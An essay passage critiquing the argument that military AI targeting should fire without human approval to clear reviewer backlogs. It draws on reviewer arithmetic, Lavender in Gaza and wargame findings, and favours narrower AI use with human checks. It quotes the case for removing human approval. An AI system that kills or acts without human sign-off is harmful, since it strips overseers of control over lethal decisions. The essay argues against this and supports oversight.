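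Drills and warnings cannot prevent a backlog when software nominates targets much faster than reviewers can check them. Suppose six reviewers each need ten minutes to check a target properly. Together they can check 36 an hour. If the software nominates 120 an hour, 672 targets will be waiting after an eight-hour shift. To keep pace, the reviewers would have to spend only three minutes on each target. Training that made them 20% faster would raise their output to about 43 an hour.

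The remedy they expect is empowered systems that can kill without human approval. Their 2024 podcast for War Room, the college's online journal, includes the line "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." But nominating fewer targets, or using the software for fewer kinds of decision, can also shorten the queue. Which option makes sense depends on why the decisions are urgent.

The case for fewer human checks is strongest in defence against a mass missile attack. A check adds nothing if the crew only has time to approve the system's recommendation, and the delay may kill them. People can still use their judgement beforehand to decide where the system may fire automatically, at what, and for how long. To do so, they need to know how it performs in the conditions where it will be used. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 under procedures better suited to a different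 kind of war.

Hill and Gerras's real-world example fits the argument less well. They quote an officer who used Lavender in Gaza: "the targets never end. You have another 36,000 waiting." On the officers' account, the army created that queue by choosing to pursue so many people, and it could have sent reviewers fewer names. The sensible response to a bottleneck like this is to slow down.

There is also reason to doubt that the faster side wins. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Despite thousands of rapid strikes, US forces had no conclusive victory nearly nine months after the war with Iran began. One war cannot settle this, and slower strikes might have achieved even less. But Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, colleagues of Hill and Gerras at the War College, drew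 a similar warning from many wargames. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, they see a significant risk that machines will rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous.

Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI built to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person with an AI adviser. The early record of AI in targeting gives this idea little support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. People still made the decisions there, so this is not a direct test of the idea, but it is a reason to ask for evidence before removing people from such decisions.

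The argument supports narrower uses of AI more than it supports removing people everywhere. Lindsay and Goldfarb reach a similar position for different reasons, according to Georgia Tech's account of their research. They think military AI works best when applied task by task in stable, bureaucratic settings, because war seldom provides plentiful, unbiased data and people disagree about its aims. For the six reviewers, this could mean that the software nominates only vehicles seen in daylight, away from towns, in conditions where a joint test has shown that it helps. If that reduces the flow to 30 targets an hour, the reviewers have 12 minutes for each one, which gives them time to apply their training.
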